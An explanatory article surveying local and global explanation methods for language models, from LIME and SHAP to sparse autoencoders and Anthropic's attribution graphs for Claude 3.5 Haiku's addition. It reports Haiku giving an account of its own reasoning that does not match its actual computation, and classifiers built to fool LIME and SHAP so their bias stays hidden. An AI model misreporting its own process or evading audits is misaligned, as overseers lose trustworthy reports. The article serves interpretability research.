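# Local and Global Explanations of Large Language Models: Finding Bias, Finding Private Data and Judging Trustworthiness

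## What local and global explanations of a language model are

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum, x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l). Here x(l−1) is the token's list from the previous layer, a(l) is what the attention sublayer brings in from other tokens, and m(l) is the output of a feed-forward sublayer, which works on each token separately. The model computes these terms using billions of numbers called weights. Training sets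 the weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types, while the activations change with every text. A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, so researchers speak of directions in that space, which are lines along which a concept such as gender varies.

Inspecting a language model's weights, which no programmer chose one by one, tells a person almost nothing about why the model answered as it did. The field of explainable AI tries to explain models' behavior, and it divides explanations into two kinds. A local explanation describes why a model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why it labeled a certain film review negative. A global explanation describes how a model behaves, or what its parts do, across all the inputs it may meet, such as what it treats as a sign of a negative review. *Explainability for Large Language Models*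 (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction, and most later surveys of the subject follow it.

There is also a formal version. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, call the model f, the prompt x and the output f(x). A local method returns a simple function g that imitates f in a neighbourhood of x, meaning on x itself and on slightly altered versions of it. Out of all the candidates, the method picks the g with the smallest value of

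loss(f, g; neighbourhood of x) + λ · complexity(g)

where the loss measures how badly g imitates f near x, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Inputs far from x don't appear in the formula at all, so g can be wrong about every one of them and still be the best possible local explanation. A global explanation has to meet a much harder condition. In the wording of *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it must be valid in the complete input space.

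### A worked example: the loan rule

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant's income in thousands, minus 10 for applicants from district D, is at least 40.

An applicant from district D earns 80. The model computes 70 and approves her. If she lived elsewhere, it would compute 80 and still approve her, so the correct explanation of her result is that she earns enough. Her neighbour earns 45. The model computes 35 and refuses him because of his district, since it would approve him with the same income in any other district.

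The formula gives different explanations for the two applicants. Around the first (incomes from 75 to 85, in or out of D), the model approves everyone, so the simplest rule that matches it perfectly is "approve". Around the second (incomes from 42 to 48, in or out of D), it approves everyone outside D and refuses everyone inside, so the simplest rule is "approve unless D", which doesn't mention income. Each explanation is exactly right about its own neighbourhood, but the two look like descriptions of different models.

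The bias is that applicants from district D need an income of 50, while everyone else needs 40. It affects only D applicants who earn at least 40 but less than 50. No single applicant's explanation shows the difference in thresholds or how many applicants it affects. If it affects 12% of D applicants, an auditor who picks ten D files at random has about a 28% chance (0.88 to the tenth power) of finding no case where the district mattered, even if every local explanation is flawless.

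The 12% can itself be calculated from local facts. An auditor takes every D applicant, changes the district and counts how many results flip. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) makes the same point about accumulating local evidence. But this only works if the auditor already suspects the district and has a fair sample of applicants. With a language model, the auditor is less likely to suspect the district because there may be no "district" box on the form. The information could be in the name of a school or a bus route halfway through a cover letter.

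A theoretical result in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) supports this. The paper studies explanations that are sets of input features sufficient to determine the output. A single decision can have exponentially many such explanations, while the global one is unique. For the applicant earning 80, income alone is sufficient, but the only set sufficient for every applicant is income and district.

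### Three things that go by the name "global"

The literature uses "global" for at least three kinds of explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates behavioural, concept-based and mechanistic interpretability, which is close to the division below.

A global explanation can be a summary of the model's behaviour. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "global" for descriptions of overall behaviour across many inputs, and *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) uses it for the model's average behaviour. "The district decides 12% of D outcomes" is a summary of this type. Calculating this figure doesn't require looking inside the model, but it depends on the applicants as much as on the model. If incomes in D rise until only 3% of applicants fall in the band, the figure drops to 3% even though the rule hasn't changed.

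Averages can also hide what one is looking for. Researchers can summarise a model's behaviour with a global surrogate, a readable model fitted to imitate the complex one on an entire dataset. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) points out that a surrogate without perfect fidelity is by definition wrong for some inputs. If a tenth of the bank's applicants come from D, the surrogate "approve if income is at least 40" agrees with the bank's model on 98.8% of all applications, and the 1.2% it gets wrong are exactly the ones the model treats unfairly.

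For Zhao and colleagues, global explanation mostly means working out what individual neurons, layers or larger modules have encoded. In the bank's model, a researcher might find a unit that is active for D applicants and inactive for everybody else. This would show that the information is present, but the same unit could exist in a model that stores the district and subtracts nothing for it. Finding out whether the model uses the information takes an intervention, such as switching the unit off and checking whether the decisions change.

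**A description of the whole mechanism** gives the rule itself. Atakishiyev and colleagues write this as f(x) ≈ F(φ₁(x), …, φₖ(x)), where each φ is the function that one part computes and F combines them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of the SIR model of epidemics, a few differential equations that anyone can use to simulate an outbreak after choosing the rates of infection and recovery. It adds that such a description is often impossible for complex deep models. For the bank, the description is one line, from which everything else follows (the gap of 10, the 12% once the incomes are known, each applicant's result).

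These differ enough in strength that "we have a global explanation" means little until one knows which of them it is.

### The methods, and where surveys file them

| Method | What the researcher gets | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each token of the input: how much it contributed to the output | Local |
| Counterfactuals | A changed input that changes the output | Local |
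| Chain of thought | The reasoning the model writes before its answer | Local |
| Probing | A test of whether activations carry a given property | Global |
| Neuron analysis | A description of the texts that activate one neuron | Global |
| Concept methods | How far outputs depend on a concept people can name | Global |
| Circuits | The connected parts that carry out one task | Global |

The simplest feature attribution method deletes one word at a time and records how far the model's confidence falls. Zhao and colleagues object that this treats words as independent, which they aren't. Better-known methods such as LIME and Shapley values are more careful versions of the same idea.

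A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They freeze the model, run it on texts with known labels (past or present tense, true or false), store the activations and train the classifier to predict the labels from them. Then they test the classifier on new texts. If it does well, the activations contain information about the label. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that separated true statements from false ones with 60% to 80% accuracy. A persistent concern about probes is that the classifier may have learned the task by itself from whatever cues were available. Researchers can partly address this by training a second probe on an unrelated control task and checking that it does much worse.

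Neuron analysis goes one unit at a time. OpenAI had its model GPT-4 describe the texts that activate a given neuron of the older GPT-2 XL, and then predict the neuron's activations on new texts from that description alone. The closer the prediction, the better the description. More than 1,000 neurons got high-scoring descriptions, according to Zhao and colleagues. Concept methods work with directions: researchers collect examples of a concept, find the direction in activation space that picks them out, and measure how the output shifts as activations move along it. (Sparse autoencoders, a later tool, find such directions without anyone naming the concept first.)

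For circuits, the standard example is a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Luo and Specia report that 26 attention heads are mainly responsible for this completion, about 1.1% of all the combinations of head and token position. This explanation is listed as global in the table, as it is in the surveys, but it covers only one kind of sentence, which is far more than a single prompt and far less than everything the model does.

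Surveys disagree about how to classify many of these methods. Luo and Specia put the analysis of transformer blocks, including their attention and feed-forward sublayers, under local analysis, while Zhao and colleagues discuss feed-forward sublayers under global explanation. Both surveys cite the finding by Geva and colleagues that feed-forward sublayers work like a memory in which patterns of text call up likely next words, but they classify it differently. Atakishiyev and colleagues treat "global" and "mechanistic" as near-synonyms. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) counts local, global and mechanistic as three separate levels, and *Beyond Model Interpretability* describes mechanistic work as extending both local and global explanation.

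*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) distinguishes evidence from the interpretation someone gives it, which clears up most of this confusion. The attention weights for one text are local evidence. If a researcher gathers them over a whole dataset and looks for recurring patterns, the interpretation is global, even though each piece of evidence came from a single input. Similarly, researchers find Geva's memories by running particular texts through the model, but their conclusion is about the sublayer in general. On this view, "local" and "global" describe the scope of a claim, and a method is labelled according to the claims people usually make with it.

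### Faithful or merely plausible

Either kind of explanation can be wrong, and it can be judged by two different standards. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked to think step by step, writes that 10 apples minus 3, plus 5, makes 12. The working is correct and plausible, but it doesn't show whether the model did the arithmetic or got 12 by matching the question to a familiar pattern.

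Asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility, so Zhao and colleagues want automatic tests for faithfulness. Two common tests apply to feature attribution. For example, a model might be 90% confident that a review is negative, and the explanation might attribute this to the words "dreadful" and "waste". If deleting those words lowers confidence to 30%, the 60-point drop is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and a large drop is good. If keeping only those words lowers confidence to 85%, the 5-point drop is its sufficiency score, and a small drop is good. Such tests don't always agree. Zhao and colleagues cite a comparison in which the method that ranks best on one metric can rank worst on another.

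Researchers use a cruder check for written explanations. They insert words that change the model's answer, then see whether the new explanation mentions them. If it doesn't, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer.

Researchers have tested global explanations less than local ones, even though global explanations involve broader claims. Zhao and colleagues found no benchmark for explanations of individual components, because nobody has the correct answers to compare them with. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) noted that researchers had tested most mechanistic hypotheses only on small or medium-sized models or on restricted subsystems.

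### Why bias, privacy and trustworthiness go to the global side

A local explanation covers one input and its close neighbours, but claims about bias, private data and trustworthiness are about many inputs. Calling a model biased is a claim about how it treats a group across many cases, as with district D. Calling it safe for private data is a claim that no prompt will get it to reproduce a person's phone number. Perfect explanations of a thousand harmless outputs would not establish this. Calling it trustworthy is a prediction of how it will behave in situations nobody has tried yet.

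This seems logically right, but the surveys don't put it nearly as neatly. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) states it most plainly, though it is about brain imaging. It recommends global interpretability for diagnosing "if the model has any inherent bias". *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, which is closer to language models, holds that global explanations matter more "from a social perspective", while end users such as clients and customers need local ones because they care about the decisions that directly affect them. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022) warns that local explanations do not generalise easily and notes that global methods have uncovered previously unknown biases.

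Zhao and colleagues divide the uses of explanation by audience rather than by local and global scope. Explanation helps end users to trust a model appropriately, and it helps researchers and developers to find unintended biases. They mean explanation in general, and their examples of finding bias include methods they class as local (examining attention patterns and tracing outputs to training data) and one they class as global (probing). Luo and Specia repeat the division by audience. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, define local and global scope, then treat bias and privacy in separate chapters without linking either topic to those definitions.

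End users' trust also differs from trustworthiness. Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as people's willingness to adopt a system and believe its output. A persuasive local explanation can raise that willingness without changing the model, and *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* cites evidence that explanations can lead people to trust models that are wrong.

On privacy, Wu and colleagues suggest examining whether and where the network stores a fact. The usual test is to ask the model, but its answer depends on how the question is phrased, and nobody knows the best phrasing in advance. On bias, they describe work by Ma and colleagues, who probed six models and linked roughly 15% to 30% of the attention heads to stereotypes. They add the serious caveat that a probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find a bias that somebody thought of beforehand.

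Kruspe (2024), in *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models*, addresses that problem mostly with local methods. Asked for a story about a tall friend and a short friend and their careers, ChatGPT made the tall one a heroic firefighter and the short one an elementary school teacher. Few bias tests would include height. To detect such biases, Kruspe proposes changing prompts and observing the output, fitting surrogate models to the results, and asking the model to write out its reasoning. The paper does not test these proposals with experiments. It leaves out most global methods because they require access to activations or the training of extra models, and many users of a language model can do neither. *A Novel Interpretability Metric for Explaining Bias in Language Models* (2024) also uses a local method, scoring each token by how far it pushes a model towards the more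 biased of two sentences.

People use local tools to look for bias, and often have no others. To make a claim about the model as a whole, they also need a way to combine many single explanations. In 2022, *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods* called for principled methods of doing this. One early approach, described in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy*, computes a heatmap of the influential features for each input and then clusters the heatmaps, so that a pattern found in hundreds of cases appears as one group.

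## A newsgroup classifier, from explaining single texts to summarising the model

Before anyone clustered heatmaps, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed another way to combine explanations of single texts. The method explains many texts one at a time, then shows people a few explanations that together cover what the model relies on. The main test case was a classifier, much simpler than a language model, that sorted posts from internet discussion groups into "atheism" and "Christianity" by the words they contained.

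The classifier correctly labelled 94% of held-out posts, which had not been used in training. But an explanation of one post showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out posts had the same kind of headers, so the accuracy score didn't reveal the problem. To test the classifier on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. It labelled 57.3% of them correctly, when guessing would get 50%. They also trained a version after removing many of the misleading words from the training posts by hand. This cleaned classifier did worse on held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web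 pages.

### Explaining one post with LIME

The explanation came from a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's outputs and no access to its insides. For a single post, it works like this:

1. Make thousands of copies of the post, deleting a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to "atheism".
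3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a surrogate model that predicts the probability by adding up one number per word present, with at most K words allowed a number other than zero.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g with the smallest value of

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies z, and f(z) is the classifier's output. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Ω(g) is zero if g uses K words or fewer and infinite if it uses more. This is the general formula for local explanations with each of its parts filled in. Minimising it exactly would take too long, so the software selects K words with a standard shortcut (the lasso) and then fits their numbers by least squares. If "Posting" ends up with 0.3, then among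 copies close to the original, those containing the word score about 0.3 higher than those without it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews. They had limited the classifiers to ten words per review, so they knew which words LIME should find, and it found more than 90% of them. However, a person could have understood these classifiers without LIME. No sum of separate word scores will describe a model well if the model responds to combinations of words even in texts very similar to the one being explained.

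### Choosing explanations with SP-LIME

One explained post is weak evidence for judging a classifier, and reading thousands of explanations is impractical. SP-LIME ("submodular pick") selects as many explanations as a person is willing to read. It starts from a table with a row for each text and a column for each word, where each entry is the absolute value of the word's LIME score in that text. A word's importance is the square root of its column total. The value of a selection is the total importance of the distinct words in its explanations.

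Here is a small invented table with every score rounded to 1 or 0:

| | Posting | Host | Re | God | church |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the reader has time for two explanations. SP-LIME picks text 2 first because it is worth about 4.6, while texts 1 and 3 are worth 3.1 each and text 4 is worth 2. Texts 1 and 3 then add nothing new, but text 4 still adds 2, so SP-LIME picks it next. The two explanations together cover all five words. Taking the two texts with the highest separate values would have left out "God" and "church". Picking one text at a time doesn't always give the best selection, but a known theorem guarantees at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage.

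A reader with time for only one explanation would not see the one for text 4. Words that matter in only a few texts get low importance, which is a drawback for anyone looking for bias against a small group.

### Whether the explanations helped people

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants knew the basics of religion but weren't experts in machine learning. They compared the original and cleaned classifiers' explanations of six posts, with six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had a hundred participants. They were good at choosing the cleaned classifier in every version, and did best when LIME produced the explanations and SP-LIME selected the posts.

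Other participants tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words they would delete. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person and showed each result to five new people. They then repeated this step, ending with 250 classifiers. Each participant took 3.6 minutes per round on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes. The repairs removed about 200 words when SP-LIME chose the posts and 157 when the choice was random. Accuracy on the web pages rose in both cases, but more with SP-LIME, although no participant knew that the web pages existed.

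A smaller study used photographs. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. (Some of them may have thought harder simply because they were answering the same questions again.)

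In all these studies, the flaw was obvious once an explanation showed it. Anyone can tell that the word "Posting" has no bearing on whether the writer believes in God. A word that sounds relevant to a decision but stands in for someone's sex or neighbourhood would be much easier to overlook.

### Shapley values and averages

Deleting one word at a time can underestimate the influence of words that give the classifier the same information. Suppose a classifier gives a post a probability of 0.5 without "Posting" and "Host", 0.8 with either of them, and 0.9 with both. Deleting either word from the full post lowers the probability by 0.1, but deleting both lowers it by 0.4.

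Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by adding the words in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. "Posting" adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after "Host", so its value is 0.2. "Host" also gets 0.2, and the two values add up to the full 0.4. For a text of n words, the value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

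where S runs over every set of words that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of words in it. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They prove that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers plus a base value must sum to the model's output, features missing from the input must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, and its scores can break the first and third conditions.

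Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on all 2ⁿ subsets of a text's n words. A 20-word sentence needs 1,048,576 runs, and each additional word doubles that number. In practice, the software uses only a sample of the subsets. Kernel SHAP, a version that Lundberg and Lee introduced, runs LIME's regression with different weights, giving the most weight to copies of the text that keep almost all or almost none of the words.

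To get a global ranking, a researcher computes the scores for many texts and averages them for each word. The signs are a trap here, as two short reviews show:

- In "not bad", the word "not" scores +0.4 towards "positive".
- In "not good", it scores −0.4.

The average is zero, the same as for a word that the model ignores. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4, which shows how much "not" matters but not in which direction. In a hiring model, a signed average would also hide the effect of a woman's name that helped applications for nursing and hurt applications for engineering.

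### Testing general rules with ExSum

An average also doesn't show how well it describes the individual cases behind it. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) introduced a way to measure this. The paper used RoBERTa, a language model, further trained to label sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, while "for" had −0.02. A reader might conclude from this that the model gives high scores to very positive words and ignores stop words such as "for" and "the".

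ExSum (short for "explanation summary") turns such a conclusion into a rule that researchers can test, such as "words more positive than 'memorable' have scores between 0.48 and 1". This rule's coverage, the share of all words it applies to, is 1.6%. Its validity, the share of those words whose scores fall in the range, is only 3.1%. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raises validity to about 90%, but the rule then excludes very little. Its sharpness, roughly the chance that a randomly chosen word's score falls outside the range, drops from 99.8% to 28.6%. The model wasn't ignoring stop words, since 36% of them had scores outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05.

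Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing nine better rules. Together the rules covered every word and held for 89.4% of words in new sentences, but random scores would satisfy them about 75% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting understanding as crude. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a completely faithful explanation of a capable model cannot be short if its task is complex, so some crudeness is unavoidable in any readable summary.

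The quicker ways of generalising did worse. SP-LIME's method of selecting texts brought in a wider variety of words than random selection, but conclusions drawn from the selected texts were generally less valid because the texts contained too few common words. Zhou and colleagues tried per-word averages on a different task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. More than 2,000 ranges, each centred on one word's average score, covered 82.3% of the words in new questions and were valid for 84.4% of those. Eleven handwritten rules of about the same sharpness covered all the words and were valid for 90.0%. In this task, a word's score depends heavily on whether it has a match in the other question, which an average for the word alone can't reflect.

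### When the scores themselves are wrong

ExSum tests whether a rule fits the scores, not whether the scores represent the model accurately. Stop words, for example, tended to get positive scores. Zhou and colleagues trace this to SHAP, because masking "the" or "of" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which the model rates as more negative. So part of the score for "the" reflects how the model handles ungrammatical text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts what happens when the input changes and the model's training prepared it for inputs altered that way.

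Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can exploit the same weakness. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. One of them labelled real defendants as high or low risk by race alone. LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every test case, and SHAP ranked a feature other than race first in 84% of them. Averaging the explanations would have produced a global ranking with the same error.

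SHAP can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives an applicant earning 80 a score of 0.8, and the average score across applicants is 0.5. SHAP's values must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so income gets +0.3. This value is the same whether the score would rise, fall or stay flat if the applicant earned slightly more, so the applicant can't learn from it whether earning more would help.

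*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this more generally. The proof covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear, meaning that features which act separately in the model get separate scores. SHAP is one such method. Another is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a blank input to the real one. For any score a feature might get and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. So no test that uses only the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing at whether the model responds to small changes in a feature, or in which direction.

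The proof is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of them. LIME and other simple local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. None of the datasets contained text. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to deleting words, because it assumes features that can take many values, while a word is either present or absent.

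Their alternative is to skip the scores and query the model many times. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for an effect of a given size, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting it. Like the bank auditor's count of flipped decisions, the method only works once someone has decided what to test.

SHAP scores can also be an unreliable guide to the direction of effects inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features, found with a sparse autoencoder, with the effects of changing those features directly. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) but showed no reliable relation to its direction.

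### Models that write long answers

A classifier gives a text one label, but in a chatbot's answer every token is both an output and an input for the tokens after it. This makes the question "what caused this output?" ambiguous. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The preceding French words help to predict "noir", while "black" accounts for its meaning, so either can be the right answer depending on the question.

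Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the standing instructions 10% and formatting tokens 36%. Someone investigating an invented fact in a summary might see most of the weight on the summary's own words and easily conclude that the source document had played no part, a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. The original scores still ranked tokens better than chance for 91% of outputs in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. But no answer was longer than 16 tokens, so it's unclear how far these figures apply to much longer answers.

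For longer texts, researchers can score whole sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a test in which the model writes a new answer from only the highlighted sentences, and a second model judges whether the original statement still follows from the new answer. By Nguyen's reasoning, this measures something different from rescoring the original answer, because the new answer is a different output.

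Highlighting also leaves out relations between words. In fact-checking, a name may matter because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Scores for individual tokens can't show such a link, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

Most of these tests alter the input and so risk the same distortions as LIME and SHAP. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) instead set up cases where they knew which text the model had used. For example, a model has learned that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, but the prompt includes a passage that falsely places them in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight that passage.

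They compared four methods on five language models. All four became less accurate as the passages grew longer. When the prompt contained two passages, deleting tokens and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while methods using attention weights favoured the earlier one. Integrated gradients and plain attention weights are widely used but were of little help in most situations. MechLight gave the best results. It builds its highlights from the attention heads that matter most when the model draws on supplied text, so researchers have to find out what those heads do across many prompts before they can use it to explain a single answer.

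## How Claude adds two numbers

If a model completes "36+59=" with "95", any sensible feature attribution puts most of the weight on "36" and "59", but this doesn't explain how the model adds them. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers on tracing the steps between a model's input and its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released the previous October. The sum 36 + 59 is their clearest example, because researchers can run every two-digit sum through the model and see what each part of the model does.

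### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A model's own neurons are poor units for an explanation, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual account of this is superposition: the model keeps track of more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining entry by a direction of its own and adds the results up, which gives an approximation of x. The directions form a dictionary, and researchers call its entries features. (In this section a "feature" is always one of these, never a word of the input.)

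Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is the average over many texts of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|zⱼ|

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two directions, with entries of 3 and 4, reproduces x exactly at a penalty of 7λ. Using only the third, with an entry of 5, also reproduces it exactly but costs 5λ, so training favours it. Nothing in the formula rewards features that make sense to people. Researchers find out whether they do by reading the texts on which a feature is most active.

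A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the model, but not how the model computes the activations at the next point. To study that computation, researchers use a transcoder, which predicts a feed-forward sublayer's output from its input, again with only a few features active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found their features at least as sparse, faithful and readable as those of sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

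Substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward sublayers gives a replacement model that has more readable parts but only roughly copies the original. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it.

### The attribution graph

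To explain a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues patch the replacement model so that its output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at the original model's values. Because these patches are correct only for that prompt, the result is a local surrogate, as in LIME, but its parts come from a dictionary that the transcoder learned from a huge range of text.

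With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

If a feature has an activity of 2 and its weight to a later feature is 1.5, it contributes 3 to the later feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. An attribution graph shows the active features, the prompt's tokens, the leftover errors and the likely answers as nodes, with these effects as arrows between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the answer, typically a tenth of them, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Then they name the features and merge those with similar roles by hand. This takes time and a lot of judgment, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method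 to reduce the labour.

### From 36 and 59 to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, the model works out the size of the sum and its last digit separately.

One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 9, which feeds one for adding 6 and 9 as last digits, which feeds one for sums ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. Features from all the paths push towards 95, and the model reaches this correct answer without having a precise total until its last layers.

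The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number, u(a), plus a contribution from the second, v(b). Suppose a feature could recognise sums of 5 directly from the two numbers, so that it was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. With a threshold of t, this means

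u(1) + v(4) > t and u(2) + v(3) > t

Adding these and regrouping gives [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 2t, so at least one of the brackets must exceed t. But the brackets are the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. A feature for a sum therefore needs intermediate features, which the table entries provide.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method taught in school. When they traced the 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before and nothing resembling that procedure. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition by a separate process. Haiku's account is a good way to add 36 and 59, and most readers would believe it, but it isn't faithful to how Haiku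 got the answer.

A carry may still matter in longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines models adding several numbers and finds that the activations for each answer digit form clusters by digit, and within each cluster by the carry from the column to the right. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a model of ten-digit addition in which noise in a hidden carry signal produces answers that are off by one.

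### From one sum to ten thousand

The graph shows which features were active on 36 + 59, but this leaves their meaning open. A feature that is active there could represent a 6 plus a 9, a sum ending in 5, or a sum in the nineties. So the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a square grid, with one number along each side. Features for the size of a sum appear as diagonal bands, and features for last digits as regular stripes or dots. An idealised version with four sums shows how this separates features that one prompt cannot:

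| Feature | 36 + 59 | 46 + 29 | 37 + 58 | 32 + 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digits 6 and 9 | active | active | – | – |
| Sum ends in 5 | active | active | active | – |
| Sum near 92 | active | – | active | active |

For prompts of this form, the grid completely describes when the feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues needed the grid because they made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text samples alone. For example, they labelled the feature for 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5. They expect labelling to be much harder for something like refusals, where there may be dozens of shades of meaning and nobody can list all the cases.

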